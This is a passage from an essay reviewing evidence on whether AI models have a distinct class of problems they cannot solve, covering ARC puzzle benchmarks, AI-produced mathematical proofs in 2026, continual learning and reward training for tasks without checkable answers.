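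Even a large drop of this kind can't reveal a distinct class of problems, because the model can solve the same problems in their plain form. The drop does show that the model's success depends on features that should be irrelevant, which matters to anyone who relies on the model.

A February 2026 survey, co-written by Peiyang Song of Caltech, sorts many such failures into those that stem from the models' design, those in particular fields, and inconsistent answers to slightly different questions. Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* gives examples of models losing track of information in long tasks and repeating an answer after the user has pointed out that it is wrong.

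These categories describe symptoms, and none comes with an exact rule for telling which problems a model will fail on. The survey's compositional tasks, such as several linked maths problems or a claim that depends on several facts, come closest because their structure defines them. But models can solve short chains of this sort, so the failures look like the collapse on long puzzles. Because the survey reviews earlier research, much of its evidence comes from models that newer ones had already replaced. Song concludes that larger models alone probably won't remove every failure and that better designs may be necessary.

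### What counts as new

Any claim about problems unlike anything in the training data requires a way to identify them. Developers of the leading models don't publish their training data, and *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* says its author knew of no good account of what the data includes. A critic can therefore explain a model's success by supposing that the data contained something similar, and a defender can explain a failure by calling the problem obscure.

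Even when a test is kept private, its tasks can resemble the training data. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. The private tasks had presumably not leaked, but the model had evidently learned a lot about tasks of that type. A developer could go much further by having a model invent millions of ARC-like tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. The private tasks would then differ from the training data only in their details.

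The foundation tried to measure novelty directly when it built ARC-AGI-3. Its designers considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and still be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test is exact but easy to pass. If each solution is 100 lines long and the two share 80 of them, a joint program needs about 120 lines. That is only 40 per cent shorter than the combined 200, so the games count as different. The test also compares the games only with one another, not with whatever a model saw in training.

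A deeper problem is that ARC doesn't separate handling new ideas from recombining old ones. Chollet and colleagues designed the public tasks to introduce every basic concept that the private ones require, and Vakde also notes that every concept in the evaluation tasks appears in the training tasks. A solver that only recombined familiar concepts could therefore, in principle, get full marks. So either recombination is enough to handle novelty, or ARC doesn't test real novelty and people's high scores on it don't show that they can handle it.

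People also struggle with some unfamiliar problems. Noughts and crosses in seven dimensions has simple rules, but hardly anyone could play it in their head. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* uses this example to argue that we expect a general intelligence to handle tasks we find easy, but don't fault it for failing at others.

Some kinds of novelty do have exact definitions. One is a problem longer than any in training, and the evidence of failure is better for this kind. *What can LLMs never do?*, a 2024 essay, describes an attempt to teach a GPT model some simple rules for updating a row of black and white cells. The model learned the rules for rows of 32 cells but failed on rows of 64 or 96. This is a failure of length generalisation, though, and a person who wanted to update a very long row would write a program, as current models can too.

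### Patches or general improvement

Many of the failures that critics published between 2022 and 2025 have since disappeared. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (April 2025), Kaj Sotala argues that this proves very little, because developers read these essays too and could fix any particular example with a small amount of extra training. He therefore said in advance that a later model passing every test in his essay would not change his mind at all.

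Sotala's examples were simple. One was a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a board of nine squares. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked its answer several times and still made illegal moves, and pieces vanished from its diagrams. Other models moved pieces diagonally. But when Sotala began by asking Claude in general terms how to solve such a puzzle, it named a suitable algorithm. When he then supplied the pieces, it wrote a program that found the shortest solution, 15 moves. In a story, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket, but Claude later had her touch the object in her pocket. Models also kept asking several questions at once after being told to ask exactly one.

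Sotala is right about published examples. If a developer would fix them whether or not its models had become more general, the fix isn't evidence that they have. But if we dismissed every success this way, nothing could refute the claim, so we should do it only where a patch is a plausible explanation. Two successes are hard to explain as patches. In 2024, the programmer Victor Taelin declared that GPT models would never solve his "A::B" problem, a puzzle he invented to show that they couldn't learn anything truly new. He offered $10,000 to anyone who proved him wrong, and someone claimed the prize within a day, too soon for anyone to have trained a new model. A reader of Sotala's essay gave the sliding puzzle to OpenAI's o3, which solved it by writing a search program. OpenAI released o3 within days of the essay, so it can hardly have trained the model on the puzzle.

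Sotala was initially about 70 per cent confident that reasoning models wouldn't change his assessment, but he lowered this to at most 30 per cent after discussing it with readers.

New puzzles could show which of the two explanations is right. Suppose someone writes 50 simple puzzles, tests a model on them and publishes the results. When the next model appears, they write 50 more by the same method and test both models on both sets. If the developer only patched the published failures, the new model will do well on the old puzzles but about as badly as its predecessor on the new ones. If the model has become more general, it will do better than its predecessor on both sets. A developer could run a stronger experiment by training two otherwise identical models, one with puzzles of a certain kind in its training data and one without, and comparing their scores on such puzzles.

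Nobody seems to have run either experiment on a large scale with leading models. The closest substitute is ARC-AGI-3, because its 110 private games differ by design from the 25 public ones. In early tests, a team at Duke University wrote software to help models play, using a few public games as a guide. With that help, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The software was a patch, because its human designers had supplied a strategy that suited only some games.

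The later gains look more general. The software that raised GPT-6 Astra from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent only preserves the model's own reasoning and contains no strategy for the games. Astra wrote the rules of each unfamiliar game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56 per cent on games that the foundation guards even more closely. The developers had never seen the games, so patches for individual games can't explain these results.

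OpenAI might have trained Astra on thousands of invented puzzle games, which could explain its results, and outsiders cannot check. Some competition entries certainly targeted the format, and one of Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 submissions used weights with extra reinforcement learning. The games are also narrow, since each has a fixed goal and nothing in them happens by chance. There is therefore good evidence that models now generalise to new games of this type, but much less that they generalise to types of task nobody has trained them on.

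*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes a test further from any existing format, in which models investigated small invented scientific domains. The models could work out the rules up to a certain level of complexity, though not reliably. This is weak but direct evidence of general ability, since no training text could have described those domains. Unsolved research problems go a step further, because a developer can't train a model on a solution that nobody has found.

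## Whether proof in mathematics contains a class that AI cannot solve

A research problem in mathematics has an exact statement, and a computer can check a proof. If language models could solve one recognisable kind of problem and never another, mathematicians should be able to say what separates the two. The most careful attempt is *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) by Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998. Gowers looked for a clear-cut classification that fitted the AI results known by mid-August. He didn't find one, but he explained why the most popular proposal fails and suggested a replacement.

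Gowers's opinion of the models had risen quickly. In May, as he wrote in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), the model produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical help from him. On 1 August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten much harder problems. One was the first example of a non-sofic group, which is a system of symmetries that rearrangements of finite sets cannot approximate. Another concerned networks in which each pair of points is joined by a line in one of k colours. Any large enough network must contain a triangle of a single colour; with two colours, six points are enough. OpenAI's model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as k increases. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

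He still doubted that models were better than people at every part of mathematics. Models work so much faster, he reasoned, that if they were better at everything, there would already be a flood of results.

### Counterexamples and proofs

Nearly all the famous AI results at that point were counterexamples. Besides the two from August, models had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, about when certain maps built from polynomials can be reversed, and Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A conjecture usually makes a claim about every object of some type, so a single exception refutes it. The solver can keep guessing until something works, as The Next Web points out, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Models may therefore be good at finding counterexamples and much worse at finding proofs.

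Testing this proposal requires a rule for what counts as a counterexample. Gowers shows with two theorems that the obvious rule, based on logical form, doesn't work. That rule would put "there is" statements on one side and "for every" statements on the other, because a counterexample establishes that something exists.

Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Written out in full, the theorem is:

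*There is a number N such that, for every odd n ≥ N, there are primes p₁, p₂ and p₃ with p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = n.*

Efim Gluskin's 1981 theorem is about normed spaces, which are different ways of measuring length in n dimensions. Each can be pictured as a shape made up of all the points within distance 1 of the centre. Ordinary length gives a round ball, while other ways of measuring give a cube or a many-sided diamond. To compare two shapes, mathematicians stretch and tilt the first until it fits inside the second as snugly as possible, then find the factor by which they must enlarge it to cover the second. This factor is the distance between the shapes, and it is 1 if they match perfectly.

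An earlier theorem by Fritz John puts every shape within √n of the round ball, so no two shapes can be more than √n × √n = n apart. In 100 dimensions the limit is therefore 100, but a cube is only 10 away from the ball, and the other familiar shapes are not much further from one another. Gluskin proved that some pairs do come close to the limit:

*There is a number c > 0 such that, for every n, there are n-dimensional shapes X and Y whose distance is at least cn.*

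He found them by building shapes around randomly chosen points and showing that two such shapes are very likely to be far apart.

The two statements have almost the same logical form: there is a number such that, for every n, there are certain objects. Yet any mathematician would call Vinogradov's result a theorem and Gluskin's an example. They differ in which part is hard, and the logical form doesn't show this. For Vinogradov, the whole difficulty is getting three primes to add up to exactly n. For Gluskin, finding shapes with n dimensions is trivial, and the difficulty is getting them far apart.

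Mathematicians can also change the form of a statement without changing the problem, for example by restating "for every x there is a suitable y" as "there is a rule that gives a suitable y for every x". And proving a universal statement often depends on finding the right object. To prove that bending and stretching cannot turn a sphere into the surface of a doughnut, mathematicians look for a quantity that differs between the two and that bending and stretching never change. A solver that could only find examples could therefore prove a great many theorems.

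Another complication is that people call an example a *counter*example only if they had reason to believe the statement it refutes. Gowers thinks few experts, if any, strongly believed that every group was sofic, so he regards the non-sofic group as simply an example, although OpenAI's paper calls it a counterexample. The line between examples and counterexamples therefore depends on what mathematicians expected rather than on the problems themselves, so it can't provide the exact membership rule that a distinct class requires.

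### Knowing which paths to drop

Gowers looked instead at how people and models search for proofs. Models know a vast amount of mathematics and can try many approaches quickly. That helps with some ways of finding an example, such as checking the standard ones or choosing at random. It helps less when the solver has to make a guess, work out why it fails and improve it, because the solver must be able to tell whether it is getting closer.

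He describes the search for a proof as a tree in which every choice of approach leads to further choices. An experienced mathematician has what he calls a "nose" for which branches are worth following and drops the rest early. As an illustration, suppose a proof takes 20 steps and each step offers five plausible options, only one of which works. That gives 5²⁰ paths, or about 95 trillion. A computer that works a thousand times faster than a person can search only about four steps deeper in the same time, because each step multiplies the work by five. A mathematician who discards bad options early enough to leave an average of 1.5 per step has about 3,300 paths to try.

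Gowers argues that if people keep an advantage anywhere, it will be on problems whose search trees are so deep and have so many branches that even a computer must drop most of the paths. His evidence that models lacked a sense of which paths to drop came partly from his own conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro. The model often reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising "until it has happened five times without any obvious progress". Experts who studied the successful AI proofs also tended to be amazed at first, then to find that the approach was not especially new.

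He gives two reasons why the sense might not develop by itself. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so the training text contains few examples of good and bad directions. A model that can succeed despite a lot of wasted effort is also under little pressure to learn to avoid it, and its inefficiency might not show until the problems become much deeper.

The first reason is weaker for reasoning models. As Gowers says, people learn this skill largely by doing research, not from published papers. Training that rewards correct answers gives models practice too. The second reason applies more directly to this training, because a wasteful search that finds the right answer can earn the same reward as an efficient one. Gowers suggests penalising models for exploring too many dead ends. Any limit on the length of an attempt already does this to some extent, because a model that wastes tokens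 on a hard problem runs out before it can earn the reward.

Gowers expects models to acquire the skill, probably quite soon. He does not claim that any particular task will always be beyond them, though The Next Web found that another outlet had summarised his post as saying that models are poor creative thinkers.

The problems he describes would not form a distinct class even if models never got better at them. The size of a search tree depends on who is searching. A solver who knows the right lemma can cover ten steps in one, so the same problem may be deeper for one mathematician than for another. A large search tree is also one of the main reasons a problem is difficult, so defining a class by tree size breaks the rule against mentioning difficulty.

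Gowers also said he would be confident that models had cleared the hurdle if one of them found a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is to find how many points you can choose, with no three on a line, from a grid in n dimensions that has three positions in each direction and whose opposite edges count as joined. The card game Set is the four-dimensional version, where the answer is 20 of the 81 cards. For large n, the best upper limit before 2016 was a little below 3ⁿ/n, and the new one was about 2.76ⁿ. In 100 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, that cut the limit from about 1 per cent of the points to about 0.02 per cent. The method was completely unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and many mathematicians then rushed to find out what else they could use it for.

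### What models have proved since August

Less than two months later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers solve 63 per cent of the problems completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. The papers cover most broad areas of mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples.

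That share would mean little if people found counterexamples much less often. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) made the comparison in December, using the 300 open problems that appear most often in the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers. Explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results that people found over the previous decade. Disproofs of all kinds make up a third of both. The sample includes about 95 AI results and, at the usual historical rate, perhaps 35 human ones, so the gap between a fifth and a quarter could easily be chance. The counterexample hypothesis was based on a handful of famous results, and it did not hold in this larger sample.

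The most famous results are no longer mostly counterexamples either. One October paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are spaced. Under the hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians could exclude only a region that gets thinner as the imaginary part grows. As a result, the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, this bound is about 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis would give about 10⁸. The mathematician Tim Santens said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

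Gowers's idea that models succeed by trying a great many things is harder to test, but the amount of computing used gives some indication. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 million to 20 million tokens. If ruling out a path takes 1,000 tokens, 20 million tokens are enough to rule out 20,000 paths, far fewer than the 95 trillion in the invented example. A model that found such a proof with this much computing must therefore have skipped nearly all the bad paths or used results that made the tree much smaller.

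Some results took far more search than others. OpenAI said the theorem about the zeros did not come from its standard procedure. Binder estimates that solving the Navier–Stokes problem, about fluid flow equations, cost $2.7 million in September, compared with an average of $110 for nine other problems with usable data. Heavy search evidently helps with some famous problems, but it doesn't explain most of the October results.

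### How original the proofs are

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the best candidate for a surprising method. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems that are too hard to solve exactly, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximation, assuming P ≠ NP. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the messages she sent him on the night of the release.

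Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few random checks can detect errors. Earlier work in the field relied on a few standard codes. The proof is also another case where theorems and examples are hard to separate, because the theorem is a general statement about hardness, but much of its proof consists of building one strange object.

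This proof partly meets the cap-set standard. It settled a central question with a method that surprised a leading expert, but Gowers also wanted a method that seems natural in hindsight. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and she thinks a proof based on a more natural code may exist. Nobody can yet tell whether the new code will be useful elsewhere, since people had barely begun to understand the proof when she wrote.

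Other results combine existing ideas. The paper on the zeros contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two known methods work together. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a trick of his in OpenAI's solutions of two problems that, in his words, "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a smooth space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer still called both solutions deeply creative, because he thinks mathematicians have a few tricks that they skilfully apply again and again. He had used this one in several unexpected places himself. A definition of originality that excluded new uses of old tricks would also exclude much of human mathematics.

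The model sometimes avoided an obstacle that had stopped everyone else. Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a procedure that can tell whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists. The same question for solutions in fractions stayed open because the natural approach required a suitable formula to define the whole numbers among the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model's proof doesn't need that definition. It is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release. Abandoning an approach that experts had pursued for decades looks much like the judgement Gowers found missing in August, though an outsider can't tell how the model came to abandon it.

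On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, along with a broader version called the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library of mathematics, and the organisation behind Lean confirmed the proof the next day.

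The proof removes the best-known example of a theorem that might have been beyond AI. It reveals much less about originality, because Alpöge released no paper that people can read. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first gave the proof's length as more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was 60,000. The length doesn't show how much searching the proof required, because Alpöge made it long on purpose and expects most of it to be unnecessary. The code also doesn't show which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude.

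Judgements of the models changed greatly in the autumn. In August, Schneier and Rafi (2026) wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that the models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. At the end of November, Yates wrote that AI had overtaken people in arguably the most difficult human mental endeavour.

### The problems left unsolved

OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). It produced something worth publishing on about 9 per cent of them and a complete solution on about 6 per cent. If mathematics contains a class of problems that AI cannot solve, some of those problems could well be among the other 3,600.

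The failures alone can't establish that such a class exists. All 4,000 problems were open, so people had failed to solve them too, and a class is distinctly hard for AI only if some other solver succeeds on it. Problems that people later solve while models keep failing would be more informative. If those problems shared a feature that the ones AI has solved lack, that feature might mark a real boundary.

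So far, the obvious features don't separate the solved problems from the unsolved ones. Logical form doesn't, since proofs and disproofs appear in the same proportions as in human work. Nor does the field, given how widely the October results are spread. Binder's figures also allow a test of fame:

| Rank by mentions in papers | Open problems in the group | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 |
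|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11–30 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 31–100 | 70 | 39 | 23 |
| 101–300 | 200 | 123 | 63 |

Problems enter the ranking when mathematicians start to write about them and leave it once solved, so each group has had many different members since 1975. People solved about 1 per cent of the problems a year in every group. AI has solved about a third of the problems in most groups in six months, with no clear trend from the top of the ranking to the bottom. It has solved half of the top ten, but that is only five problems, and the companies probably tried hardest on those.

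Fame, however, is a poor measure of difficulty. The difficulty of unsolved problems is hard to measure because the usual sign of a hard problem is that nobody has solved it. Saying that the problems AI fails to solve are "only harder" is then close to repeating that AI fails to solve them. One way to avoid this circularity is to have an expert judge the difficulty in advance and then see which problems AI solves.

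In August, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on 68 open conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the problems that Erdős posed or studied, picked the ones that seemed the hardest and most interesting. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal. The models had to write complete Lean proofs or disproofs without human help, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours for each conjecture. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 (3 per cent), and four other models settled none. Because the list was fixed beforehand and every failure counted, the test avoids a bias that the mathematician Terence Tao had complained about, which is that companies announce their successes and not their failures.

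According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom had once hoped that modern techniques would clear away the easier Erdős problems and leave a core that would "demonstrate the limits of our knowledge". The 68 conjectures are close to that core. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of them had solutions by 29 October, many from OpenAI's release. A quarter of the hardest problems were thus solved within three months, mostly because a stronger model attempted them. We would expect this if the problems differed mainly in difficulty, but it does not guarantee that AI can solve the remaining 51.

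The same thing happened with more famous problems. In August, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried the Millennium problems without success, according to Understanding AI. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven problems. By the end of November, AI had settled two of them, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. A classification based on the August failures would have been out of date within weeks.

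In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, the mathematics professor Vince Vatter wrote that models don't fail in the order that people would, which counts against "only harder". They could solve some problems that take a person years of study to approach, yet stumbled on basic logic. If he is right, human difficulty is the wrong scale, and a problem that looks easy to a mathematician may be hard for a model. Models could have their own single scale of difficulty, or several abilities that improve at different rates. Vatter was describing models from around the time of the 2025 Olympiad, and nobody has yet identified a weakness of this kind that later models failed to overcome.

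Gowers suggested a better experiment than counting successes on open problems. Researchers could withhold part of the mathematical literature from weaker models and give them problems chosen to require different kinds of search. For example, a model trained only on texts from before 2016 could try the cap-set problem. People have solved it, so a failure would satisfy the requirement that another solver succeeds, and a success could not come from having read the proof. If such models could find long routine proofs but never one like the cap-set proof, however large developers made them, that would be the first good evidence for a boundary inside mathematics. The experiment would be expensive because someone would have to train a strong model on much less text and keep later ideas out of it.

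### Theories and concepts

Many mathematicians would instead say that AI solves problems but doesn't build theories or invent the concepts that make problems worth solving. Tao's prediction in June was similar. As IEEE Spectrum described it, large teams would divide up the work, with people taking the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical labour (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem he considers his second best, although it is "shockingly easy to prove". Once the preliminaries are right, the proof takes a few pages of ordinary group theory, and the preliminaries are easier still. Nearly all the value lay in finding the right setting. A test that measured only the difficulty of the proof would score this theorem low, and training on such tests would not reward a system for looking for others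 like it.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and say that, by definition, a proof must be something people can share, follow and gain insight from. By this definition, AI hasn't proved the Riemann hypothesis. But the definition doesn't identify a problem that AI failed to solve, because the computer-checked argument still settles whether the hypothesis is true. An explanation is still missing, and models can help with that too. When Moshkovitz couldn't find clear statements of what the new code's noise test achieves, she asked GPT-6 Astra, which put them together from passages throughout the paper.

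The record of 2026 is also poor evidence that AI can't build theories. OpenAI's model received problems with definite answers, and nobody asked it to propose a new field. Mathematicians may take decades to recognise a theory as important, and these results are only a few months old. There are small signs that the results are leading to further work, as theories do. Four other papers in the October release cite the one on the zeros, and at least one follow-up has appeared elsewhere.

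Problem-solving and theory-building are also less separate than the claim assumes. Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s partly to attack the Weil conjectures, which concern the number of solutions to certain equations. Some problems may be practically impossible to solve without new concepts. If models keep solving the hardest problems, either they are inventing such concepts or the problems never needed them. The new code in the Unique Games proof may be such a concept, but that will become clear only from its later use.

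For the claim to define a candidate for a distinct class, it needs a rule for recognising a good concept. One possible rule is that a good concept shortens many proofs. For example, if 40 theorems have proofs averaging 30 pages, the proofs take up 1,200 pages in all. If a new definition needs 50 pages of groundwork but cuts each proof to ten pages, the total falls to 450 pages, a saving of 750. If the proofs were formal, a computer could measure the saving, and a model trained only on older mathematics could try to rediscover concepts known to have saved a lot.

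The measure is crude because a definition might shorten proofs without helping anyone understand them, and the result would depend on the choice of the 40 theorems. Any rule this exact also complicates the claim, because it creates a problem with a checkable answer. Developers could train models to "find a definition that shortens these proofs by at least half," as they train them on contest mathematics. Models might still fail, and repeated failure would be much stronger evidence than the present impression that AI lacks concepts. Nobody has reported such a test on a large scale.

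Without an exact rule, the claim depends on experts' judgement of which ideas are deep and which questions deserve attention. Experts often agree, so they are probably judging something real. But their judgements are slow and expensive to obtain, which makes them hard to use either to prove that AI lacks this ability or to train AI to have it.

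## Learning on the job and judgement without a checkable answer

Most jobs involve more than answering self-contained questions. A video editor spends months learning what an employer likes, and a manager may wait years to find out whether a decision was right. Many critics who accept that AI can prove hard theorems expect it to fail at this kind of work. But because these are activities rather than problems, it is harder to say exactly what would count as failure.

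### What a model keeps from one day to the next

A model's weights stay the same after training until its developer releases a new version, but the model can still adapt within a session because each forward pass draws on the text so far. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes co-writing essays with a model whose first suggestions were always bad. The suggestions improved after he showed it his own rewrites of several paragraphs, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

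Patel wanted models capable of continual learning, the ability to keep getting better at a task through experience. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast. The models did this work moderately well, but they never improved with experience as people did, so he kept paying people to do it.

Developers have several ways to work around fixed weights. The simplest is to let the model reread everything. A context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, so a job involving 50,000 words of reading and discussion a day fills it in 15 working days. The software can then replace older text with a summary, but summaries leave things out. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary omitted the reason for it. *Learning on the Job*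 (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a study in which such summaries lost 60 per cent of the facts.

The system can also save notes in files and search them later. Files hold far more than a context window, but they help only if the model searches when it needs a note and the search finds the right one.

Retraining changes the weights themselves, which is closer to what practice does to a brain. It is expensive, every update needs new safety tests, and new training can overwrite old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so he has an interest in this being true. If he is right, developers are choosing to keep weights fixed, and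 neural networks do not require it.

Patel doubts that text can replace practice. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and gives the next student written instructions. However good the instructions become, no beginner will be able to play Charlie Parker from them. The comparison is most convincing for physical skills, which are very hard to put into words. It is less convincing for written work, because a note can include the edited paragraph itself, not just a description of it, and the model reading the note is not a beginner.

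Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied that longer contexts and better retrieval would soon look indistinguishable from continual learning. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that even without continual learning, people would reorganise their work around what the models can do.

### How far notes go

Tablan and colleagues tested written memory on 97 banking tasks, using their own company's memory system. In each task, a model talked to a simulated customer, looked up the bank's rules in about 700 documents and made changes to a database. The model tried every task four times. Without memory, it could search the documents but kept nothing from earlier attempts. With memory, it wrote itself a rule after each attempt. In one version of the test, it was told only whether it had succeeded, and in another it also received the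 correct list of actions after a failure.

Mistral Large, an openly available model, succeeded 1.6 times as often with the verdict alone as it did without memory, and 2.6 times as often with corrections. Corrections raised the success rate of the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. Each model also did better when it read the other's notes, whereas people can't pass on their experience so easily.

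The results are less encouraging about learning in the fuller sense. In the first round, when any notes could only have come from other tasks, the models with memory did no better than those without. This suggests they were mostly remembering lessons about particular tasks, not getting better at banking. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. With corrections, it solved only 22 of these and kept failing the other 62, even though it received the correct actions after each failure. This may be partly because the memory system saved just one rule per attempt, but a human trainee given the answers would probably have done better.

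Some of the loss comes from condensing experience into notes. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra did much worse with only its own notes than with its full reasoning preserved, even though its weights were the same. Preserving the full reasoning is feasible for a short game but not for six months of office work.

### Learning from few examples

Even if a model could update its weights on the job, it might need too many examples to learn much. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made this argument in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He thinks models are far worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations, and that this difference is fundamental.

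Sutskever compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. This would explain why a model that excels in programming contests can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

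One possible reply is that people inherit most of what they need from evolution. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because they could already recognise cars at the age of five. But evolution can't have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, and people also learn those from far less data than models do. Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning.

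His claim is mainly about training. Once trained, a model can often pick up a new rule from three examples, as the ARC puzzles show. He doesn't claim that the difference is permanent, and he cites the human brain as evidence that a machine could learn this way. But he allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make the brain harder to copy.

More data can make up for poor generalisation if the data exists. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) gives an example where the data may not exist. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answered that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks,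 so training a model for each would cost more than it saved. People are valuable because they don't need separate training for every such task.

Patel's argument is about how much work it takes to build a training process, and that depends on who builds it. If a programming agent could collect the slides, train a small image classifier and test it in an afternoon, a separate model for each task might be worthwhile. Someone would still have to label enough slides, so a task with only five known examples would remain difficult.

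### Training for work that nobody can mark

Developers made much of their recent progress by rewarding correct answers. Sutskever explains in the same interview why this works badly on long tasks. The model may take hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution, and it learns nothing until that solution is scored. The training program then applies the score to every step, good or bad.

A value function, a part of the system that estimates along the way how well things are going, would help. A chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong without playing to the end. Sutskever thinks people have a very reliable value function, which emotions partly supply. He expects value functions to make training more efficient but says a model could learn the same things without one, only more slowly.

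The results of a business strategy or a research programme may take years to arrive, and they depend partly on luck. If one strategy succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, telling them apart under the usual statistical standards would take nearly 400 trials of each. A developer can run 800 programming exercises in a morning, but no company can launch 800 comparable products. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, discussed an extreme case in which it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough.

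When quality is a matter of taste, developers can use people's opinions as the score. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) how companies pay workers to choose the best of several answers and train models on their choices. But this rewards whatever the workers like, and a busy worker may prefer a confident, well-organised answer to a better one.

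The lack of checkable answers would matter less for reward training if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other tasks. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says they do, though he gives no measurements. His example is reasoning models, which researchers developed on school mathematics and simple programming and which people now find useful in many other fields.

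A comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus offers weak evidence that skills carried over. In spring 2026, it had 65 of its own bots predict real events, nearly all with the same instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.94 points with reasoning set high and 6.20 in the ordinary version. For GPT-5.2, the scores were 8.62 and 6.47. The evidence is weak because the margins of error overlap, and GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, came seventh with a specially tuned prompt. Developers may also have trained some of these models on forecasting questions.

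### Forecasting, where the check comes late

Forecasting is still the best test of judgement available, because nobody knows the answers when forecasters make their predictions, but anyone can check them later. Typical questions in the Metaculus tournament asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date.

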